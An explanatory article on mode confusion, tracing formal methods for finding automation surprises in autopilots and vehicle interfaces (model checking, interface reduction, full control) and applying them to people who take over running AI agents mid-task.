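# Detecting mode confusion when people take over running AI agents

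## What is mode confusion, and what does taking over a running agent involve?

Mode confusion is a user's mistaken belief about which mode a machine is in, which leads them to expect the wrong result from pressing a button or leaving the machine alone. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem mostly in airliner cockpits. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The display read "3.3", which in the active mode meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The crew intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute.

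The same mistake can occur wherever a person shares control with automation, which now includes AI agents. These are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks in many steps, for instance in a web browser, with little supervision. A person who takes over an agent halfway through a task has to work out what it was doing, what it may do next and which of its actions are still under way.

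Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to update 3,000 prices from a spreadsheet. The agent starts a script that updates one product at a time and takes several minutes to finish. The owner notices that the script is using the column without sales tax, clicks "Take over" and sees a banner that says "You are in control." The owner then corrects the prices of a dozen best-selling products by hand. But the click only stopped the agent from starting new actions. The script is still running, and when it reaches those dozen products, it replaces the corrected prices with the wrong ones. Nothing has malfunctioned. The banner correctly showed who could start the next action, but it didn't show that the script was still running.

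### Modes, mental models and surprises

A mode is a state of a system in which an input or event has a different effect than it would in other states. Andre and Degani (1997) explain the idea with a universal remote control in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* Someone watching a film on a video recorder presses "mute" to take a phone call, and nothing happens, because the remote is in video mode and the mute command works only in television mode. The remote has no display, so users have to remember which mode button they pressed last.

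The shop owner's session shows the same banner in both of its modes. A price typed by hand stays as typed in one mode, but may not last in the other, where the script is still running.

A state machine is a description of a system as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. Andre and Degani draw one for a car's cruise control, after an incident in which Degani was the driver. Without a further state that follows braking, it has four states:

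| State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | What happens if the driver lifts a foot off the gas pedal |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | The car keeps slowing down |
| Ready (on, no speed set) | Driver | The car keeps slowing down |
| Active (holding 40 mph) | Machine | Nothing: the foot is already off the pedal |
| Overridden (driver accelerates past 40 mph) | Driver, for now | The car slows to 40 mph, then the machine holds it there |

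Switching the cruise control on moves it from off to ready, and pressing "set speed" makes it active. Pressing the gas pedal overrides it. When the car slows back to the set speed, the cruise control becomes active again without any action by the driver. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues call this an indirect mode change, meaning that the automation changes mode without an explicit command from its operator. The cruise control has no other indirect mode changes.

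Degani had set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He lifted his foot to coast down the ramp, and just below 40 the cruise control took over the speed again. He lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which happened to be empty. Degani had taken over from running automation when he pressed the pedal. The cruise control stayed engaged, but no indicator in the car showed this.

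Degani had a mental model at the exit, meaning a user's working beliefs about how a system behaves. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, explains that operators use such models to guide what they do, and that an automation surprise occurs when the system departs from what the model predicts. Rushby considers mode confusion a rich source of automation surprises, but there are other causes. For example, the shop owner might know exactly what is running and who is in control, and still be surprised when the agent resumes work and decides to redesign the product page.

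Degani's incident involved more than forgetfulness, because the cruise control's switches stand in the same position whether the device is ready or overridden. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the machine could not have told from the controls what would happen next. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats mode errors as breakdowns of the person and the machine together. An error requires both that the user loses track of the mode and that the machine responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. Rushby goes further in a passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, arguing that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately.

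A belief can also become wrong well before anyone notices. Bredereke and Lankenau construct a machine with four modes and a user whose mental model has only three. If the user enters a, a, a, a, the machine does what the user expects at every step. If the user enters a, b, a, a, the machine enters the missing fourth mode at the second input, but its outputs still match the user's expectations at the second and third steps. The user is surprised only at the fourth. Similarly, each of the shop owner's corrections appears to work when it is saved, and the evidence that it didn't arrives minutes later.

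Researchers have not fully agreed on what counts as mode confusion. Bredereke and Lankenau found that earlier work had not rigorously defined the term, so they proposed a definition. They treat two conditions as different modes only if the system's future behaviour may differ between them in a way that matters for safety. Mode confusion exists when the machine, as the user perceives it, can do something that the user's model rules out, or can fail to do something that the model requires. People who know what they do not know are therefore not confused. For example, an owner who suspects that the script may still be running, and waits, is uncertain but will not be surprised. Bredereke and Lankenau read the definition used by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her group as stricter, because it requires the machine and the user's model to match in both directions. The looser standard seems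 more realistic for agents, whose users can rarely predict every step, but Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that keeping several possibilities in mind at once can quickly exceed what a person can manage.

### Inside an agent session

An agent session is one continuous run of an AI agent on a task, with its tools, permissions and history. It includes the language model and the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tools, enforces permissions and draws the interface.

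The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness passes the model the user's instruction and a record of everything that has happened since. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or clicking a button. The harness checks the request against the permission mode, the setting that determines which tool calls need the user's approval. It then runs the call, blocks it or prompts the user to approve it. When the call returns, the harness adds the result to the record, and the model produces its next request.

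OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that uses the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen. Its tool calls are clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, and they return new screenshots. OpenAI explains that the model keeps acting until it decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

The permission mode is a mode in the same sense as the remote control's. The default setting in the browser that OpenAI currently offers its agent is "Always ask", according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. Under this setting, the agent has to check with the user before using a website. Under "Always allow", which OpenAI discourages, the agent can use the website without checking. Consequential actions need a separate confirmation under every setting. A user who has forgotten which setting is active will misjudge what the agent can do unattended.

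Some actions continue after the turn of the loop that started them. A harness may launch a long command in the background and return to the model at once, or a website may go on processing an order after the click that placed it. The control state is the part of a session's state that specifies who may act, under what limits, and which actions are still pending. The shop owner's banner showed who could act but not which actions were still pending.

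The division between harness and model matters for formal analysis of a session. Given the same state and the same event, the harness always does the same thing, so an engineer can write its modes down as a state machine, much as Andre and Degani did for the cruise control. Nobody can do this for the language model. Its next request depends on billions of numerical weights and usually on a random draw, so the same history can produce different requests on different runs. An analyst can still include the model in a formal description, but only as a source of requests that might arrive in any order. The analyst can use this description to determine whether a pending command survives a click on "Take over", but not whether the agent will redesign the product page.

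### Ways of stepping in

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes two ways for a user to regain control. Interruption covers both pausing and stopping the agent. Takeover lets the user act directly in the task environment or carry out steps of the agent's workflow. Finer distinctions are useful here because each kind of intervention leaves the session in a different state.

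Pausing holds back the next tool call and preserves the session. Interrupting cuts off the current step, whether the model is generating text or a tool is running. In the shop, a pause would have left the script running, just as the takeover did. An interruption might have stopped it partway through the catalogue, leaving some prices updated and the rest unchanged.

When a user steers an agent by sending it a message, the agent stays in charge. The correction has no effect until the model next reads its history, so a message that arrives during a ten-minute command can go unread for up to ten minutes.

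In a takeover, the person takes direct control while the task is unfinished, typing and clicking in the same browser or desktop that the agent was using. In a handback, the person returns control to the agent so it can continue the task. Handback also carries a risk, because the person may have changed things that the agent's history does not record. The person and the agent can therefore each misread the situation, but only the person's misreading is mode confusion.

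Either the user or the agent can start a takeover. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that the user could take control and hand it back, and that the agent could also assign control to the user. An agent that asks for help has usually stopped to wait for it. A user who steps in unprompted does so at an arbitrary moment, quite possibly in the middle of a tool call, so pending actions are most likely to cause trouble in these takeovers. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the system should then abort at once, finish the current step, or offer a safe way to roll back what it has done.

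Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 as a research preview for US Pro subscribers, was an early consumer product with a named takeover mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) states that users could take over the remote browser at any point. OpenAI had also trained the agent to request a takeover for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. For privacy, Operator did not collect or screenshot what users entered while they were in control. The announcement has no rule for an action already under way when the user takes over.

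Operator also had a "watch mode", which required the user to supervise the agent closely on sensitive sites such as email. It is easy to confuse with takeover mode. Feng and colleagues write that Operator stopped taking screenshots in watch mode, but OpenAI's announcement describes this as a feature of takeover mode, a difference that matters to a user about to type a password.

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the company has since replaced that product with ChatGPT Work, where users can still take over the cloud browser.

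### Looking for the confusion in advance

Rodriguez and colleagues report that pilots who lose track of their automation ask questions like "What will it do next?" and "How do I stop it from doing that?" People who take over an agent need answers to the same questions, often quickly. The usual test of whether an interface provides those answers is to watch people use it. Such experiments are valuable, but Rushby points out that they cover only a small fraction of the possible interactions between person and machine.

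Rushby instead proposes writing down both the machine and a plausible mental model of it as state machines, then having a computer search all their joint behaviour for a point where they diverge. Real systems often have too many states to search, and nobody can directly observe what an operator believes, but Rushby thinks suitable simplification can overcome both obstacles. Bredereke and Lankenau give some reason for caution about the second, since users constantly learn and forget, and while working they focus on the knowledge they consider relevant.

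An engineer can write down how an agent's harness behaves, and can infer what a reasonable person would believe about it from the banner, buttons and documentation. It is not yet known whether searching that design can show, before anyone uses it, where the person who takes over will misread the session.

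## How can a computer search find mode confusion before anyone uses the system?

Rushby's search is a form of model checking, which explores every state that a system can reach. The system here is a composite model, in which the machine and the user's mental model run side by side on the same events. Rushby presented the method in 1999 and published it in a journal in 2002. He tried it on an autopilot that had already surprised a crew in a simulator, so he knew of at least one mistake that the search should find.

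### The climb through 5,000 feet

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. Everett Palmer of NASA reported several cases in which a crew strayed from its assigned altitude. In one, the crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet, and air traffic control then cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there.

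The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a set rate, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant, and in altitude hold it stays level. In either climbing mode, the aircraft levels off at the altitude on the dial only if a separate setting, the altitude capture, is armed. Otherwise it keeps climbing.

The captain set a target altitude of 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture setting, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to its target for the autopilot to begin levelling off, so the autopilot entered a fourth pitch mode, also called altitude capture, and disarmed the capture setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet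 per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, with nothing set to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed its target. He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded.

In fact the capture had armed, and the captain had cancelled it by turning the wheel. If he had turned it a second earlier, he would only have changed the rate of climb. The only sign that turning the wheel would now cancel the capture was a small display window that went from "ALT" to blank. According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a step-by-step slide of the incident, the pilot looked at the mode display before reaching for the wheel, and the mode changed as he reached.

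### Writing down the autopilot and the pilot

Rushby describes the autopilot with one variable for its pitch mode, which has four possible values, and another for whether the capture is armed. A third variable, "ideal capture", represents the pilot's belief about whether the aircraft will level off at its target.

In the pilot's mental model, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. Once the pilot arms the capture, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot disarms it. This model has no altitude capture pitch mode. Rushby notes that a pilot might know the mode exists but regard it as the autopilot's internal way of levelling off. Leaving it out isn't necessarily a mistake, since a good mental model omits whatever the user doesn't need to know. The search is meant to find out whether the pilot needs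 to know about this mode.

Six rules then specify how each event changes the variables:

| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Pitch mode becomes vertical speed | None |
| Pilot selects airspeed | Pitch mode becomes airspeed | None |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Pitch mode becomes altitude hold | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture switches between armed and disarmed | Ideal capture switches too |
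| Aircraft gets near the target | If the capture is armed, pitch mode becomes altitude capture and the capture disarms | None |
| Aircraft arrives at the target | If the capture is armed or the pitch mode is altitude capture, pitch mode becomes altitude hold and the capture disarms | Ideal capture turns off |

The two descriptions use different variables, so Rushby also has to define what it means for them to agree. The real autopilot will level off in either of two situations: the capture is armed, or the autopilot is already in the altitude capture pitch mode. The pilot's belief is therefore correct when

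ideal capture = (capture armed OR pitch mode is altitude capture).

A condition like this, which must hold in every state the system can reach, is called an invariant.

Rushby gave the rules and the invariant to Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a search program from David Dill's group at Stanford University. Murφ begins in a starting state, applies every rule it can, and checks the invariant in each resulting state. It repeats this from each new state until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. Pilots can press buttons in endlessly many orders, but the three variables have only 16 possible combinations of values, so trying every event in every reachable combination covers sequences of any length.

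### The first error trace

The search took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer and found a violation. Murφ then printed an error trace, the sequence of events that leads to the broken condition:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Ideal capture | Does the invariant hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | Off | Yes |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | On | Yes |
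| Aircraft gets near the target | Altitude capture | No | On | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | On | No |

In the third row the capture is no longer armed, but the pilot still expects the aircraft to level off. The invariant holds because the autopilot is in the altitude capture pitch mode and will level off, so the pilot's simplified model gives the right prediction for the wrong reason. The prediction fails in the last row, where selecting vertical speed takes the autopilot out of that pitch mode and the aircraft will no longer level off as the pilot expects.

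This is what happened in the simulator, except that the captain had also switched to airspeed mode earlier, which made no difference. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) reach the same sequence in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* by drawing the two state machines and comparing them by eye. In *Murphi busts an altitude* (1999), Palmer reports that his own Murφ model also failed on the sequence of human and machine events recorded in the simulator.

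### Three repairs

Two years before Rushby presented his method, *Designing automation to reduce operator errors* (Leveson and Palmer, 1997) described a way to look for such problems in a formal specification that people can also read. Leveson and Palmer applied it to the same incident, searching by hand for design features that tend to mislead operators. Looking for one such feature, the indirect mode change, led them to the autopilot's automatic switch into altitude capture and its confusing interaction with the armed setting. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft has levelled off.

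Rushby translated this remedy into his own model. Getting near the target no longer disarms the capture, but entering altitude hold does. The original error disappeared, because the capture now stays armed when a pilot turns the wheel near the target. But Murφ printed a new trace with only two events, in which the pilot arms the capture and then selects altitude hold.

Suppose a crew climbing to 5,000 feet pauses at 3,000 by selecting altitude hold. Under the repaired design, this disarms the capture. In the crew's mental model the capture is still armed, so when they resume the climb, they'll expect to level off at 5,000 feet, but the plane will climb past it. The repair had moved the original surprise to a different situation. Rushby checked Leveson and Palmer's specification and found the same problem, which their manual analysis had not reported. He notes that they had warned that their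 solution "may violate other goals or desired behaviors" of the autopilot, and that its designers would have to check.

Rushby's second repair lets altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it, so the capture takes effect again when the climb resumes. He says that other interpretations would be equally reasonable, and that he doesn't know what a real MD-88 does here. The search then found a third surprise. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft gets near its target, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. Under the pilot's model, the aircraft should keep climbing. The capture is disarmed, but the autopilot is still in the altitude capture pitch mode, so the aircraft levels off.

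For simplicity, Rushby made the capture button do nothing while the autopilot is in altitude capture. This version passed, with Murφ reaching 7 states and firing 41 rules. Six rules in each of seven states would make 42 firings, but the blocked button removes one.

The second surprise shows that a repair can create a new error, and the third shows that one error can hide another. A version of the third existed in the original autopilot, where pressing the button during levelling-off would have armed the capture that the pilot meant to cancel. Murφ stops at the first violation it finds, so Rushby did not see this one until he had dealt with the others. A designer therefore has to repeat the whole search after every change, which is practical only because each search is so fast. None of Rushby's took more than a quarter of a second, and he says that adjusting a model and rerunning it takes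 minutes.

Passing the search doesn't make the final version a good design. Leveson and Palmer had pointed out that the autopilot might "ping-pong" between pitch modes under their remedy. If the capture stays armed near the target and the pilot selects vertical speed, the autopilot may immediately go back to levelling off. Rushby's invariant allows this, because the aircraft does level off as the pilot expects. The blocked button is also questionable. In *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, Lüttgen and Carreno (1999) search a different flight guidance system for three kinds of possible sources of mode confusion, including ignored crew inputs.

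The last repair also has a subtler problem. Rushby wrote the autopilot and the pilot's model as a single set of rules, so when he blocked the button press, he blocked its effect on both. This assumes that the pilot knows the button does nothing during altitude capture, a mode that the pilot's model was supposed to leave out. If only the autopilot ignored the press, the pilot would believe that the capture was off while the aircraft levelled off, and the search would find a mismatch again. Bredereke and Lankenau describe later work in which Bettina Buth modelled the same incident with the machine and the pilot separated, and they report that Rushby has since acknowledged the need for this. Separating them makes it harder to change the pilot's model by accident while repairing the machine.

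### A pilot who forgets

So far the pilot in the model has had a perfect memory. At Dill's suggestion, Rushby added a rule called "whoops", which can flip the pilot's belief at any moment. It represents a pilot who misremembers whether the capture is on, rather than one who merely forgets. Unsurprisingly, Murφ then found numerous errors.

Rushby then gave the autopilot a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed. He also had the pilot check the light before every action and correct the belief to match. The invariant still failed, because the pilot's belief is wrong between the lapse and the next look. Rushby argues that this doesn't matter if the pilot corrects the belief before acting on it. He therefore replaced the invariant with a narrower condition, which requires the pilot's belief to match the autopilot's state immediately after each of the pilot's four possible actions. The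 repaired design passed, and Rushby concludes that it won't surprise a forgetful pilot who follows the light, or a pilot who never forgets, with or without the light.

That conclusion assumes that surprises follow an action, but a pilot can also be surprised after leaving the controls alone. For example, a pilot who wrongly remembers arming the capture may wait for the aircraft to level off, and the narrower condition would miss the problem. Elsewhere in the paper, Rushby adds a check that could catch this. It requires that when the aircraft reaches its target and the pilot expects a capture, the autopilot is in altitude hold. He notes that the final design passes this check only if there are no "whoops" events.

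The model also treats looking at the light and acting as one indivisible step, which leaves no time for the autopilot to change mode in between. In the simulator, the mode changed a tenth of a second before the captain moved the wheel. This simplification is enough to make the search miss the original incident. With the same light and the same blocked button, the unrepaired autopilot also satisfies the narrower condition. When the modelled captain reaches for the wheel near 5,000 feet, the light is already off, so he stops expecting a ceiling, and the autopilot provides none. The real aircraft already had a very similar indicator, a window that went from "ALT" to blank.

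An analyst could fix this by writing the look and the action as two separate rules. The search could then place the automatic mode change between them. The unrepaired autopilot would fail when the captain sees that the capture is armed, the aircraft gets near its target, and the captain then turns the wheel. Rushby's repaired autopilot would handle this sequence because its capture stays armed throughout. Changing when the capture disarms helps this captain more than the light does, because he had no time to read a light.

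### What the model can leave out

Rushby's autopilot model contains no altitudes, speeds or times, so it permits sequences of events that no real aircraft could produce. For example, the modelled aircraft can get near its target several times in a row, or reach it before getting near it.

Leaving out physical constraints is safe when the search is looking for states that should never occur, because it adds sequences of events to the model and removes none. Murφ still checks everything a real aircraft could do, so if no sequence breaks the invariant, no realistic one does. Rushby points out that this argument does not extend to conditions requiring something to happen eventually, such as "an armed capture will at some point level the aircraft". Adding a constraint to the model could remove the event that the condition requires.

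The drawback is false alarms, which Rushby calls "false drops". For instance, his model allows an aircraft flying level 2,000 feet below its target to "arrive" at that target. A designer who added the condition that level flight must never disarm the capture would get an error trace describing this impossible flight. The designer would then add just enough detail to the model to exclude it and run the search again. Rushby didn't need to do this for the MD-88, because all three of his error traces describe things a real crew could do.

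Leaving out one of the pilot's possible actions, by contrast, removes sequences that could really happen. The MD-88 model has no event in which the pilot changes the target altitude during the climb, so the search cannot find any surprise that such a change would cause. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, examines a surprise of this kind in the Boeing 737's autopilot.

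Suppose that a 737 is climbing to 27,000 feet, and that its autopilot starts to level off as it passes 25,000. At 26,000 feet the pilot dials in a new target:

| New target | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 26,500 feet | Continues climbing and levels off at 26,500 |
| 25,500 feet | Turns around, descends and levels off at 25,500 |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot compares the new target with the altitude at which it began levelling off, in this case 25,000 feet. If the target is above that altitude, the aircraft flies to it. If it is below, the aircraft keeps climbing with no set altitude at which to stop. This happened to a crew in 1989. They were passing 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing slowly. Neither pilot noticed until the controller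 asked for their altitude, when they were at 28,500 feet.

To reproduce this, Rushby had to put altitude into the model, because the autopilot's behaviour depends on how several altitudes compare. He reduced altitude to eleven levels and let the aircraft move one level at a time. Murφ still explored the few hundred states and found the surprise in a fraction of a second.

### Choosing a mental model

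This kind of search is only as informative as the mental model it uses, and the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that extracting an accurate model from an operator remains a challenge. Rushby's *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (2001) argues that designers don't need to extract one, because they want to know whether a design is prone to confusion, not what a particular pilot thinks. They can use a generic model based on the manual, what the displays show, and the expectation that the machine behaves fairly regularly.

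Manuals describe what beginners learn, but operators' mental models change with experience. Rushby draws on the psychologist Denis Javaux, who proposes that operators simplify their models by forgetting transitions they rarely encounter and merging similar rules into one. Rushby suggests that a program could apply both simplifications automatically. Designers would first check the full model from the manual against the machine, then check the simplified version, and change the design whenever either check failed. The aim is a machine that people can predict correctly even after they have forgotten the unusual cases.

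Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, test part of this idea on the Airbus A320. If the aircraft went too fast during a descent, its autopilot would switch to a mode that flew toward the altitude set on a dial. Pilots on their final approach may already have set that dial to a higher altitude, in case they need to abandon the landing. Extending the flaps too early lowers the maximum permitted speed and can trigger the switch, so an aircraft that was descending to land begins to climb. A search of their model, which had six variables and about ten rules, found this sequence. The search found the sequence again when they gave the pilot a mental model that omitted the rare switch. They then tried a design that stays in the same mode and descends less steeply, and the search found no problem.

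Airbus had already introduced that second design after several such incidents, and Crow and colleagues acknowledge that their example is an after-the-fact reconstruction. So are the MD-88 and 737 examples. In all three cases, the analysts knew what had gone wrong before they chose which variables to include, and a team working on a new design would not have that help. The altitude hold error in Leveson and Palmer's remedy is better evidence that the method can find problems in advance. Two specialists had studied that design closely and not reported the error, and Rushby wasn't looking for it when the search found it. However, the remedy was only a proposal, and no pilot ever flew with it. Only experiments can show whether real operators get confused where such searches predict they will.

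The 737 also shows that sometimes no mental model is good enough. Rushby first tried a model based on what pilots usually see, in which the aircraft always levels off at the newly dialled altitude. This model is wrong when the aircraft climbs without limit. He then tried the model implied by the training manual, in which the aircraft levels off only if the new target lies ahead of its current position. This model is wrong when the aircraft turns around and descends to a target it has already passed. No compromise between the two can work either, because the autopilot's response depends on the altitude at which it began levelling off, and the cockpit does not display that altitude.

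## How much must a display show for its user to predict the machine?

Displaying every internal value would prevent gaps like the one in the Boeing 737's cockpit, but no pilot could keep track of them all. Degani, who was the driver in the cruise control incident, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, looked for the least information that still lets a user predict a machine's modes. Like Rushby, they run a machine and a mental model side by side and search for mismatches. They can also start from the machine alone and derive a display and a mental model that produce no mismatches.

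### Comparing a machine with its manual

Heymann and Degani explain the method in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, using a vehicle's transmission as an example. The driver selects low, medium or high speed with a lever. Within each speed, the transmission shifts automatically between internal settings: L1, L2 and L3 in low, M1 and M2 in medium, and H1, H2 and H3 in high. Pushing the lever up in L1 or L2 selects medium, but pushing it up in L3 selects high.

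The analyst first writes down the machine model, with all eight states and the events that move the machine between them. A task specification then sorts these states into the classes the user must tell apart, here low, medium and high. The driver should always know the current speed and the speed that the next push or pull will select, but the internal settings matter only if they affect that prediction.

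The interface determines which machine events the user can perceive. Heymann and Degani write this as a mapping, Π. For a machine event e, Π(e) is the event itself if the interface shows it individually, the name of its group if the interface shows only that some event in the group has happened, or nothing if the interface doesn't show it at all. The user model is the mental model that an attentive user would form from the manual, the training and the display.

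The composite model pairs a machine state q with a user model state p. When an event occurs that the user can perceive, both move to their next states. When a hidden event occurs, only the machine moves. Three kinds of fault can appear in the pairs that this process reaches:

| Fault | Condition at the pair (q, p) | What it means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | The class of q differs from the class that p indicates | The user believes the machine is in the wrong mode |
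| Restricting state | A perceptible event e can occur in q, but the user model has no transition for Π(e) from p | The machine can change in a way that nobody told the user about |
| Augmenting state | The user model has a transition from p for some event, but no machine event with that label can occur in q | The user expects a change that the machine does not allow |

Heymann and Degani check the transmission for error states and for restricting states, which they call blocking states. A display that shows only low, medium and high is inadequate, because a driver in low cannot tell which speed the next push will select. An obvious improvement is to split low into two display modes, "Low 1" for when a push selects medium and "Low 2" for when it selects high. An automatic up-shift would change the display from one to the other.

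The composite model of this design contains an error state, although the design looks reasonable. Starting from L1, a single up-shift moves the machine to L2 and changes the display to "Low 2". The driver then pushes the lever expecting high speed but gets medium. The display changes after one up-shift, but the lever's effect changes only after two.

### The altitude that no display keeps

The same comparison explains the altitude problem that Rushby examined in the 737. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) bases its machine model of such an autopilot on extensive simulator flights and its user model on the manufacturer's training manuals. One possible task specification is that the pilot must always be able to tell whether the aircraft will eventually level off at the altitude on the dial.

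Under this requirement, the vertical speed mode has to be split into two conditions. The aircraft is either heading for the selected altitude, where it will level off, or climbing or descending without limit. The mode display is the same in both. A pilot can tell which applies by checking whether the selected altitude lies ahead of the aircraft, but Degani and colleagues report that many pilots do not know this.

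The machine model has twelve events, but the pilot's model has only seven, because five of the machine's events share one label and two others share another. Selecting an altitude beyond the start of the capture and selecting one behind it are different events in the machine model, but the pilot's model labels both "move the altitude dial". In the composite model, this label leads from the capture mode to two different conditions, only one of which ends with the aircraft levelling off at the new altitude. A second ambiguity appears in the comparison for one form of altitude hold, where moving the vertical speed wheel has two possible outcomes that the pilot's model does not distinguish.

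Degani and colleagues distinguish an inadequate display from an inadequate user model, and this autopilot has both problems. In vertical speed mode, the cockpit shows both altitudes that the pilot has to compare, so better training could solve the problem. During the capture, training would help only a pilot who happened to note the altitude at which levelling off began. Displaying that altitude would not be enough unless pilots also learned what it was for. The team found several reports in NASA's incident database of crews changing the selected altitude during a capture on this autopilot, including the report of the climb past 27,000 feet.

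How much the display has to show also depends on the task. Degani and colleagues describe a simple machine that goes from state 1 to state 5 on a single command. An internal condition determines whether it passes through state 3 on the way. An operator who only wants to reach state 5 can ignore the condition. If the task requires the machine to pass through state 3, the operator must be able to check the condition before giving the command.

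### Merging states that the user never has to tell apart

Heymann and Degani start with the full machine model and merge as many of its states as they can. The full model is always correct as a user model, provided that each event has only one possible outcome in each state and the user can perceive every event. Designers could instead propose displays and check them one at a time, but this might take a long time, and a display that passed might still be more complicated than necessary.

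Two states are compatible, meaning that the user never has to tell them apart, if they meet two conditions. They belong to the same class, and any sequence of events that both can follow takes them to states that also share a class. Since there may be infinitely many such sequences, the procedure looks for incompatible pairs instead:

1. Mark every pair of states from different classes as incompatible.
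2. For each remaining pair, list the pairs that it leads to, taking each event that can occur in both states.
3. Mark a pair as incompatible if any pair on its list is incompatible. Repeat this step until it produces no new marks.
4. Treat all unmarked pairs as compatible.

A smaller transmission with five states shows how this works. Suppose it has only low speed (L1, L2 and L3) and high speed (H1 and H2), and shifts up and down automatically within each. Pushing the lever up in L3 selects H1, but has no effect in L1 or L2. Pulling it down from H1 or H2 selects L1. The merge table has one cell for each pair of states:

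| | L1 | L2 | L3 | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L2** | Separate (round 2): an up-shift leads to L2 and L3 | | | |
| **L3** | Separate (round 1): a push leads to L1 and H1 | Separate (round 1): a push leads to L2 and H1 | | |
| **H1** | Separate (different speeds) | Separate (different speeds) | Separate (different speeds) | |
| **H2** | Separate (different speeds) | Separate (different speeds) | Separate (different speeds) | Merge: a pull leads to L1 from both |

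Only H1 and H2 can merge, so the user model needs four states: L1, L2, L3 and high. L1 and L2 have to stay separate, even though the lever has no effect in either, because after one up-shift from L2 the lever will select high speed, while after one up-shift from L1 it will still do nothing. A driver who didn't know the starting state could not predict what the lever would do after the shift.

The procedure reduces the original transmission's eight states to five: L1, L2, L3, medium and high. Three of these are low-speed states, so dividing low speed into two display modes was not enough.

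A larger group of states can merge if every pair in it is compatible. The procedure looks for a set of these groups that covers every machine state and includes no unnecessary group. The groups may overlap, because the comparison considers only events that can occur in both states. In a nine-state example, states 1 and 2 are each compatible with state 3 but not with each other, so state 3 belongs to two groups. Heymann and Degani then simplify the events. An event can be left off the display if it never moves the user model to a different state, and several events can share a label if they always have the same effect. These steps reduce the example from nine states and 25 transitions to a user model with five states and 16 transitions.

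Some machines have several irreducible user models, and designers can choose among them. Heymann and Degani acknowledge that the resulting models are not necessarily intuitive or easy to relate to the underlying machine. A merged state may not match anything an engineer or driver has a name for, so the model with the fewest states could be harder to learn than a larger one with familiar distinctions. A NASA team that included both researchers later built the comparison and the generator into UIVerify, a web-based tool, and demonstrated it on a flight control system's interface.

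### Full control

In this method, an analyst has to specify which modes the user must distinguish. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, propose a requirement that does not depend on this choice. They divide a system's actions into commands, which the user triggers, observations, which the system triggers and the user can notice, and internal actions, which the user cannot notice. A mental model gives full control if two conditions hold after every sequence of commands and observations that the system and the model can both follow:

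- commands in the mental model = commands available on the system
- observations the system can produce ⊆ observations in the mental model

The symbol ⊆ means that the mental model must include all of the system's possible observations but may include others. Commands must match exactly because the user decides when to issue them. A user who wrongly thinks a command is available will try it and fail, and one who doesn't know about an available command cannot use part of the system. But the user doesn't control when observations occur, so Combéfis and Pecheur allow the mental model to include observations that never happen. A restricting state therefore always violates full control, while an augmenting state does so only if the extra event is a command.

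To check for full control, a model checker explores the composite model and looks for a reachable pair that breaks either condition. The check doesn't require information about what the modes mean, so it is easy to apply to any system, but it can miss serious surprises. The MD-88 captain expected the aircraft to level off, and it never did. Full control permits this kind of mistake because levelling off is an observation. If every button works in every state, even a mental model with a single state gives full control. A user with that model knows that all the buttons work and that anything might happen, but cannot predict which altitude the aircraft will reach.

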